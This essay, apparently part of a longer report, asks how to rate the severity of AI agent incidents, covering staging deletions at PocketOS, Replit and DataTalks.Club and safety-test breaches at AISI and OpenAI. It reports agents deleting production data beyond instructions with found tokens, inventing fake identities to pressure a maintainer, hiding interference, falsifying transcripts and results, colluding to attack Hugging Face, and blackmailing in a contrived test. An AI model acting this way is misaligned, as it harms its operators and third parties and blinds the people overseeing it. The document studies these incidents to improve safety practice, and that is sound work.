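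Supporters of rating by reach can reply that a high severity rating means the event was dangerous, not that the agent was to blame. The review may well end with a token that has narrower permissions and no change to the agent. This is a good answer, and it is also the view's main practical benefit, since replacing a token is usually easier than changing how a model behaves.

But the agent had the same wide token the day before the deletion. If access alone set the rating, every job the agent ran with it would be a serious incident, including the ones where it deleted the right records and stopped. The deletion was different because the agent went beyond its instructions, which raised the probability of damage to production. So the probabilities in the expected-loss formula depend partly on how the agent behaves, and a company can't estimate them from a list of permissions alone.

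The argument from luck also applies to rating by reach. Neither agent chose its token, so from the agent's side the difference in access is as much luck as the order of the list. Rating by reach still measures how much danger the shop was in, because the wide token did put production at risk. But it is much less useful for deciding whether to keep using the agents, since the one with the narrow token may get a wider one next month.

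## The view that severity should follow what the behaviour shows about the agent

Rating by conduct gives the shop's two database deletions the same severity, because each agent would presumably have done the same thing with the other's token.

The argument is that agents in staging and production usually run from the same model, which is a file of numbers, so if the staging agent ignores an instruction, the production agent may well ignore it too. A disk failure in staging, by contrast, is weak evidence about the disks in production, because they are different objects.

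A model also runs far more often in production than in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. One test run therefore represents a very large number of later runs, and misconduct in a test may be the first instance of something that will happen many times. If so, it matters more than a single accident in production.

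Companies sometimes reason this way already. In September 2026, Anthropic took a more serious view of its July incidents because it had looked more closely at how the models behaved, not because it had found more damage.

### What one bad run in 1,000 implies

Suppose the shop gives its agent 1,000 staging jobs, picked at random from the kind of work it will do in production. The agent deletes a table it was told to leave alone in one of them. If the rate is the same in production, the shop should expect about 1,000 such acts per million jobs.

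That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from one event. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 25 to 5,600 per million. If the true rate were 25 per million, a test of this size would find at least one bad act only 2.5% of the time. If it were 5,600 per million, the test would find one or none only 2.5% of the time.

An agent that completes 1,000 test runs without a bad act could still commit roughly 3,000 bad acts per million runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − p)^1000, which is still 5% when p is about 0.3%.

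| Bad acts in 1,000 test runs | Best estimate per million live runs | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 to 5,600 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,800 to 18,300 |

The first two ranges overlap a lot, so one bad act doesn't make the worst case much worse. The act mainly shows that the rate isn't zero.

A different agent might have wrongly deleted one production table in a million live jobs, at a cost of $10,000. If the staging agent's rate carried over and each deletion cost the same, a million live jobs would cost about $10 million, or $250,000 at the bottom of the interval. The staging deletion did no harm, but it suggests much larger losses in production.

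A given failure rate is more serious the more the agent will be used. If the agent wrongly deletes something in one job out of 1,000 and the shop runs 3,000 jobs a year, the shop should expect about three wrongful deletions a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^3000, or 95%. The company that makes the model may have thousands of customers like the shop, so it has more reason than the shop to worry about the same event, if someone reports it.

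An average rate can also hide how the risk is spread. Jones and colleagues sample many answers to the same query to measure its "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. For the shop, 1 in 1,000 could mean that every job carries a 0.1% risk, or that one unusual job in 1,000 goes wrong every time. Rerunning the failed job 100 times would help distinguish these cases. If the agent deletes the table in 90 of the reruns, the shop needs to know how often that kind of job comes up in production.

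The paper uses the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger set. When it extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. The shop's calculation depends on the same assumption, which critics of AI safety tests think is often false.

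### The case against contrived tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version of this criticism. The paper comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It is about research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, but most of its points apply to any misconduct in a test.

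They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported remarkable feats until the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. AI testers may similarly design tests that prompt the behaviour they are looking for.

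A well-known experiment at Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, who led the study, describes how the team built the scenario. If a model chose something harmless, such as emailing the chief executive, the researchers added a line saying he was on a plane. They kept removing options until the harmful one was the best one left.

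The rate of blackmail in that scenario can't be used to predict the rate in ordinary offices, because it depends on how hard the researchers worked to produce it. Lynch accepts much of this. In a later study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that they deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the details to particular models. They ran each scenario 20 times per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not enough to rank the models.

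The critics also suspect that models in these tests are playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues point out that an actor who plays a gangster on stage is not therefore likely to hurt anyone at home. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail lends this some support. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. But the comparison with actors is limited, because an agent that slips into the role of a saboteur in production has real credentials, while a stage gangster has no real weapon. Role-play is a reason to doubt that the behaviour will recur, but it wouldn't make the behaviour any less harmful if it did.

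Sometimes a test result is alarming only because of the story around the test. Nobody would worry if a model had instructions to recommend one dessert, learned that another was better, and wavered between them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model wavering between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing much the same thing. To find out, testers need a control condition, a second version of the test that differs in only one respect.

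Inferring an agent's dispositions from its behaviour also requires repeated observations. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and one call isn't enough to tell which. Similarly, if an agent deletes the wrong table once, that isn't enough to tell whether it meant to do something wrong or made a mistake.

Defenders of the tests reply that extreme scenarios are meant to reveal what can go wrong, not how often it will. Lynch adds that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Other researchers told Transformer that the criticisms apply to some studies and not others, which the 2025 paper acknowledges. José Orallo, who works on AI evaluation at Cambridge, thinks testers should ask how likely a behaviour is, what makes it likelier and what causes it.

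Some test designers check how realistic their scenarios are. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people rated 100 scenarios on plausibility. The average rating was only moderate, partly because some scenarios were adversarial probes that bore little resemblance to typical use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) instead measures how well different methods find rare bad behaviour among the responses a model would plausibly give anyway. Failures found this way would be harder to dismiss as the tester's invention.

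Another objection is that the stakes are too high to wait for good evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that judging evidence by how much its conclusion matters leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right that the stakes shouldn't affect how evidence is judged, but a company can record that the evidence is weak and still restrict an agent while it investigates.

### What the test asked for and what the agent added

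Whether misconduct should count against an agent depends partly on whether the test invited it, accidentally allowed it, or did neither. An incident at AISI in July 2026 involved all three cases. The institute had asked agents to solve a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

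In the exercise, AISI asked the agents to attack the simulated network, so a break-in is evidence of an agent's ability and shouldn't count against its conduct.

AISI permitted other conduct unintentionally. It had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, but had not told them to use it only for that. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. If an agent then searched outside websites for another way to finish, the fault lay mostly with the test, and AISI could fix it with clearer instructions or more restricted internet access.

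In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the change. The maintainer refused. AISI had never told the agent to deceive anyone, and in some runs agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. This should count against the agent, because its decision to deceive a stranger did not come from the exercise and could recur in a different job.

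Experts disagreed about the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. Mitchell's description fits the attack on the simulated network well, but it fits the fake identities less well because the task was to get into a network, not to manipulate a person.

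AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Its researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This advice is consistent with AISI's 2025 critique. AISI had called there for repeated tests under varied conditions, and the new investigation included some.

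A company can use a small version of this method to sort its own incidents. Suppose it told an agent to "tidy up" the staging database and the agent deleted the order table. The company can rerun the job with an explicit instruction to keep that table. If the agent now keeps it, the original instruction was probably at fault. If the agent deletes it again, the problem is with the agent.

Concealment should raise the rating further. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, agents worked on an AI experiment they had ethical objections to. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but it told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 and hid it in 11. Both overrode the people in charge, but a team that knows about the interference can undo it.

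### Whether behaviour transfers

Someone could accept all these distinctions and still give the fake identities a low rating. The remaining disagreement is over whether behaviour transfers from one environment to another, which determines whether a bad test run is a sample of what will happen in production or mostly a result of the test conditions.

The rate of misbehaviour in a test need not match the rate in production. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise. The same rate in production would mean about 209,000 such runs per million, and there is no sign of anything like that. The exercise was about hacking, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off.

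A broader tendency might carry over from tests to real use even if the rate doesn't. An agent that will deceive a stranger to finish a hacking exercise may also cut corners to finish an ordinary job. Agents do disobey people outside tests. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, that documented nearly 700 real cases in six months. However, a count of reported cases doesn't give a rate or show that tests would have predicted them. Better behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of their training or because they could tell they were in a test.

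The objection about contrived tests is much weaker for staging than for evaluations. Nobody designed the shop's staging job to tempt the agent, and the agent had the same instructions and safeguards it would have in production. The arithmetic requires a random sample, and the shop's staging jobs are much closer to one than a hacking exercise with the filters off is, unless the shop changes the model or its instructions before release.

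## Does a staging label keep an agent away from live systems?

The label "staging" describes a system's purpose but doesn't restrict an agent that works there. A live server checks the credential sent with a command, not whether the sender was only supposed to be testing. An agent working in staging can therefore damage production if it has a production credential. Whether a company can safely treat staging incidents as minor depends on whether agents there can reach such credentials, and on what they do when they find one.

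### How live access gets into staging

To save time, a programmer who needs a token for one small job tends to create whichever kind is easiest, and it often gives far more access than the job requires. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, offers tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or a single project. The easiest route there led to a token with more access than the work needed. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab concedes on Railway's behalf that its process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

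Programs need tokens and passwords to run, so programmers often keep them in a settings file next to the code. If that file names the live database, a program on the programmer's own machine acts on live data. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes an agent that received a request about a single database field and dropped 87 production tables, because the local settings file pointed at the production database.

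Two reports suggest that such lapses are common, although both come from companies that sell software to address them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* found at least one plain-text credential in 35% of the private code repositories scanned. Perforce Delphix's *State of Data Compliance and Security Report* (2024) found that 54% of the large organisations surveyed had already had sensitive data breached or stolen from a system outside production. Neither figure measures how often an agent could have used the exposed credentials or data. A plain-text credential may not give access to anything important, and survey respondents may define a breach very broadly.

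Teams put live data into test systems because invented records rarely contain the odd names, half-finished orders and old formats that make real software fail. Some companies copy the data, as GitLab does in disguised form for its staging system. Others connect the development version directly to the live database, which is cheaper but far more dangerous.

A backup protects against a mistake only if the mistake can't affect the backup too. Some hosting services delete a database's backups along with the database unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

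The last common route is the deployment pipeline, the automated system that carries new code from testing to production. It needs production credentials, and because it runs unattended, it can't answer a confirmation prompt. Abdelwahab explains that pipelines and scripts had long relied on Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands. Railway carried out a command once the program sending it had proved its identity, so it treated an agent that had found a token the same way as a pipeline.

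### Why agents find it

A programmer who hits a login error in staging can ask a colleague, and usually has some idea which files she shouldn't open. An agent is more likely to keep trying. It can read through a folder in seconds and may assume it can use any key it finds there. Abdelwahab argues that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even where the API treats them alike, but that agents often don't. Railway had an interest in stressing the agent's role, but experiments partly support his argument.

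*SNARE* (Qu, Liu et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on a harmless task, moving an old database to a new layout. The folder also contained a file with live production credentials. All four agents opened it and copied the credentials into files they produced. The prompt asked them to reuse the existing configuration, so opening the file was arguably reasonable, but copying the credentials was not, because the agents could have referred to them without writing them out.

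Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.5% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. This figure doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary work, because the researchers' software steered runs towards the scenarios that most often caused trouble and added small pressures to them.

An earlier benchmark by much the same team, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows that an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on its instructions. It ran each scenario in two versions, identical except that one included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with that paragraph, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. In one scenario, three of the four agents tested were asked to tidy a folder and deleted the only copy of some production credentials along with the rubbish. People working in staging may be especially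 likely to leave the paragraph out, since the label makes it seem unnecessary.

The software around the model, usually called the framework, also matters. It supplies the model's tools and determines when the agent must ask permission. In the earlier benchmark, agents using OpenHands, which pauses to ask, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Agents using three more permissive products did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. But in *SNARE*, the worst combination was OpenHands with the model GLM-5, at 57.2%. Both studies found that the framework makes a large difference, but they don't show which framework is safest.

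Agents may also fail to recognise live access when they have it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents as offline simulations and ran current models in them. It examined 164 runs in which two of the models caused harm. In 64 of these, the agent had already read something that revealed the danger but never mentioned it before acting.

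### PocketOS

The best-known deletion that began in staging happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking, payment and customer-record software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in staging, its login details did not match the ones the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway kept the company's data. The deletion required a token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the job.

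PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every command Railway's API accepted, including the one that deletes storage. The agent sent a single request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the production database and the backups attached to the volume were gone. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

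On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April he wrote that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports. Railway also changed its API to give customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, as it announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026). People who deleted storage by hand on its website already had that protection.

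Railway's staff knew about the difference before PocketOS lost its data. On 13 April, another customer lost a database volume and asked for it back. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. That loss showed that all customers were at risk, but Railway fixed the problem only after the much more public PocketOS case.

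If the volume had held only staging data, the agent would have behaved just as badly, but PocketOS might have lost only a few hours. The company would probably have called the incident minor, if it recorded one at all, and the token would have stayed in its file.

### Where the accounts conflict

Crane says that the agent was working in staging, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on digital security, writes that the developer gave the model access to production. The two descriptions are compatible because the task concerned staging, while the agent could read files on a machine that held a token for the whole account. PocketOS had therefore unintentionally given the agent access to production, and only the wording of the task restricted it to staging.

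The two companies also disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that customers could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, so every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the widest access available. Railway seems to be right that PocketOS could have limited the token to one project, or even one environment. But that would have restricted where a program could act without restricting it to managing domains, so part of Crane's complaint may stand.

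Crane wrote that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, so a copy must have survived somewhere. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, the company still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

Some later summaries get the damage wrong. The machine-written summary in an OECD incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), mentions a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote in his post that he had been waiting 30 hours for an answer about recovery, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. Halamish and Tokarev (2026) state in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report from the security company Cyera, that some recent data was lost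 for good. They wrote a month after Railway and Crane had both announced the recovery, and probably relied on press reports from the first few days.

These errors matter for a severity rating based on harm. Between Saturday and Monday, the apparent loss shrank from three months of records to none, although the disruption was real. A rating made on the first day would have needed revision, and one based on the incorrect summary might still be too high.

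Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules and Railway for its tokens, backups and lack of a confirmation step. He left the model's responsibility for later. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when Railway recovered the data. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), from a firm that advises security teams, attributes the core failure to "human design choices", above all giving the agent excessive access. Those choices explain how the agent could delete the database, but not why it tried to when its job required no deletion.

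### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. Its reply listed the rules it had broken, and the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". Crane presented the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many news reports quoted it.

If the explanation is accurate, it affects how to rate the agent's conduct. An agent that deletes live data after identifying it as live is more alarming than one that mistakes it for a test copy, though that is also a bad error. But a language model answers a question like Crane's by generating a plausible reply from the conversation so far. It may have no reliable access to what produced its earlier action, and it is likely to give a contrite explanation when an angry user asks for one.

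Other agents have given false accounts of what they did. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 runs, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm. The researchers therefore judged each run by checking what happened to the files and records. YoloFS's *Study breakdown* covers public reports of agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction was known, it apologised in 21% of cases, gave a false account in 11% (for example, by inventing successful test results), and overlooked the damage in the rest.

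The confession is useful where someone can check it. Crane could confirm from the request which token the agent had used and what it had deleted. It is unknown whether the agent believed it was only touching staging. Even if it did, it deleted something without permission, using a key it had not been given for the job.

### Replit

Replit's website has an agent that writes and runs software for users. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying the agent on an app with a live database. He had ordered a freeze on all changes and had told the agent many times to do nothing without permission. The agent wiped the database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

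The development version of Lemkin's app shared one database with the live app, so his agent could delete live data without finding a stray key. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he tried it and recovered the data. He blamed the product, asking how anyone could use it in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion should never have been possible. The company began giving apps separate databases for development and production.

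Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database was the problem. They built a small app with a broken search function and asked agents to repair it during a freeze. In one version, the app's automatic tests ran on the live database and rebuilt one of its tables, so an agent that checked its repair in the normal way wiped 1,206 live records. In the other, the same tests ran on a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 runs with the temporary one.

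This is good evidence that separating the databases removes the danger, but weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin. The researchers couldn't see Replit's logs and had to reconstruct the agent's steps from public reports. When they gave the same job to two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, both asked for permission and deleted nothing in three runs each.

Across 108 simulations of reported incidents, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of runs once the researchers had removed the hazard. Repeating the relevant rule in the user's message was less effective than removing the hazard. When the researchers tried this in the simulations that most often went wrong, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs. A warning that named both the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would delete the live database, worked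 better. It cut harm to 1 run in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though other models still caused harm in up to 62% of runs.

An engineer who writes "you are in staging, don't touch production" in the prompt is relying on one of the weaker protections. Separate databases and credentials work even when the agent is wrong about which environment it is in.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he describes using Claude Code on 26 February 2026 to move a new website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep the site separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

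Grigorev managed the setup with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes servers from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a "state file", which he had left on an old computer. Without the file, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to build everything again. He noticed, stopped the build and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was doing that, Grigorev copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it and proposed having Terraform remove everything it had built, calling this cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. But the old file described the live course platform, so Terraform destroyed the platform, along with its automatic backups and the database holding two and a half years of homework, projects and course results.

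Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had more than 1.9 million rows. He now pays about 10% more for his cloud service because he upgraded his support plan that night to get faster help.

Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault because he relied too much on the agent and on backups he hadn't tested. Fortune (2026) traces it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop that left the software unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. Both explanations are fair, although the agent also switched to a much broader method of deletion than it had started with. Nobody had labelled this work "staging", but Grigorev and the agent both treated the resources as disposable duplicates, which was as dangerous as a wrong label would have been.

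He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he is considering separate cloud accounts for the new site's development and production. In an interview on Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he also argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. As another precaution, his system now builds a full copy of the production database every night to prove that the backup works. The test is sensible, but it spreads live data by putting all the students' records on a second system.

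### The Kiro outage

The incident with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, involved only a live system. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending on Amazon's cloud, failed in one of AWS's two regions in China. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate" the environment, causing a 13-hour outage. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes an unnamed source of the newspaper as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent had a human operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve its changes.

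Amazon disputes the cause. It blames the outage on user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It also says the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries, and it denies a second outage that the newspaper reported. Neither side describes any lost data.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. A misconfigured role made it possible for Kiro to tear down a live system, and the agent then decided to do so. Amazon's statement covers only the role. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that often criticises the company, reports that Kiro tore down and replaced a production environment, which is compatible with Amazon's version.

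Whoever is right, the outage is weak evidence about staging labels, since the engineers had knowingly put the agent to work on a live system. It is more useful as an example of how to respond to an event with little customer impact. Amazon says it reviews operational incidents "irrespective of customer impact", and after this one it made peer review mandatory for production access. A company could likewise review staging incidents without calling them all severe.

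### Microsoft's test account

Test systems gave access to live ones before AI agents existed. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for Russian intelligence had read the email of some of its senior leaders and staff in its security and legal teams. The hackers got in through an old test account with a weak password and no second login step, then reached the mailboxes through an old test application that still had extensive permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems. In March Microsoft added that the hackers had used information from the emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems.

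A stranger logged in to a forgotten Microsoft test account, and the account's permissions made that login the start of a serious breach that went on for weeks before Microsoft noticed. A severity rating based on the "test" label would have treated the login as minor.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because the Russian hackers were looking for a way into Microsoft, while the PocketOS agent was trying to finish a job. A company can expect attackers to search every test system for such permissions, but an agent will probably find them only if its task leads it there. However, attackers first have to break in, whereas a coding agent starts inside with access to the programmer's files.

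### What the counts can show

Four well-known cases can't show how often this happens. Only the PocketOS case clearly involved an agent crossing from staging into production. Lemkin's agent was doing development work on a shared database, Grigorev's was working on live infrastructure, and Kiro was in production from the start. Several groups have tried to count agent failures more widely.

The most quoted figure is Cyera's count of 188 cases in which agents harmed organisations without any attacker. To get it, Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. Cyera sells data security, including a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

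The report's categories add up to 218 cases, not 188: 59 of poor access control, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. Some cases may belong to two categories, but the report doesn't explain the difference, and elsewhere it gives 18 for what appears to be the data category. The 137 cases of damage include robotaxis that stopped in traffic, which has little to do with a company's databases. One example of exposed data is a customer-service database that anyone could reach, and it isn't clear that an agent did anything wrong there. These problems, together with the mistake about PocketOS, make 188 a rough figure. The largest group within it, 65 cases of deleted data or code, is probably more dependable, because deletions are easy to recognise. Cyera also acknowledges that its sources favour incidents "public and dramatic enough to be reported".

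Academic collections are more careful and find a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76, and two more contradicted their sources altogether. One of those two had a headline blaming an agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that human error was the cause. Of the 72 incidents that passed their checks and had done real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The most common cause, in 23 of the 72, was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment, folder or recipient.

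*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records, including 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent security. They warn that such records can't establish a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble and people seldom report a safeguard that worked.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the source of the YoloFS figures, comes closest to measuring whether damage stays inside the project an agent is working on. It draws on 290 public reports, mostly complaints that users filed on GitHub. Among the cases with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% of the damage fell outside the project, such as in the user's home folder or stored credentials. In 40% of cases, nobody could fully undo the damage. These are shares of reported problems, and users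 are more likely to report a wiped home folder than a broken test file.

None of the four collections sorts its cases by whether the agent was working in development, staging or production. Even if one did, its figures would be skewed because serious cases are more likely to become public. Suppose agents cause 10,000 mishaps in staging and 100 of them reach production. If half of those 100 become public, and only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones does, the public record will contain 50 serious cases and about 10 harmless ones. In that record, 83% of staging mishaps spread to live systems, when the true figure is 1%.

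Changes in risk are also hard to detect from the public record. If the true figure were ten times higher, with 1,000 mishaps reaching production, the record would contain 500 serious cases and 9 harmless ones, so 98% would be serious. That is only 15 percentage points above the current apparent rate. The total number of cases would rise too, but it also rises when more people use agents. Wang and colleagues' eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, and nobody can say how much of that increase comes from growth in use, reporting or risk.

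The cases show that an agent given a staging task can destroy live data without an attacker's involvement or any unusual skill. They don't show how likely this is at a given company, which an expected-loss calculation would require. A company with strictly separate accounts and credentials may have hundreds of staging mishaps that never reach production.

Each company can learn more from its own systems than from the public record. After a staging incident, an engineer can list the credentials the agent could read and check what each one opens. At PocketOS, this check would have revealed the domain token before anyone lost a booking. If a company keeps these lists for a year, it will know in what share of its staging incidents the agent could reach live data, including the harmless incidents that no outside collection will count.

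## Safety tests in which agents reached real systems

In these deletions, the companies lost their own data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents they were testing had acted on other people's systems. All three organizations were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

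### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents ran on a research model that the company never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. OpenAI had designed the tests to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other.

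Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack.

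According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one. They took production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud service, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. Wijk and colleagues didn't check the extent of the damage because that was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

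OpenAI found no effect on its products or its own customers' data, so it would give the event a low rating based on customer impact. Hugging Face could reasonably rate the same event SEV-1 on PagerDuty's scale, because the agents downloaded a private file from one of its users' accounts.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents already had their flag but believed the scoring system would reject it because they had found it the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring system didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

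The agents' conduct was worse than a mistaken choice of target. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. A few refused, including one that wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small trials of falsification and could not rule out subtler cases. Tampering is serious even when it hides nothing important, because anyone rating an incident by conduct needs accurate transcripts.

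### Warning signs that broke nothing

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage still did not understand how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
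| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed an internal software service | Responders opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and learned the next day that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face break-in |

OpenAI paused the tests in early July only after something had stopped working. The company doesn't say what severity its staff gave the June alert, but they responded as one would expect of people who rate events by harm. They also had some excuse, because the evaluation asked agents to attack things and probing a network may have looked like normal behaviour.

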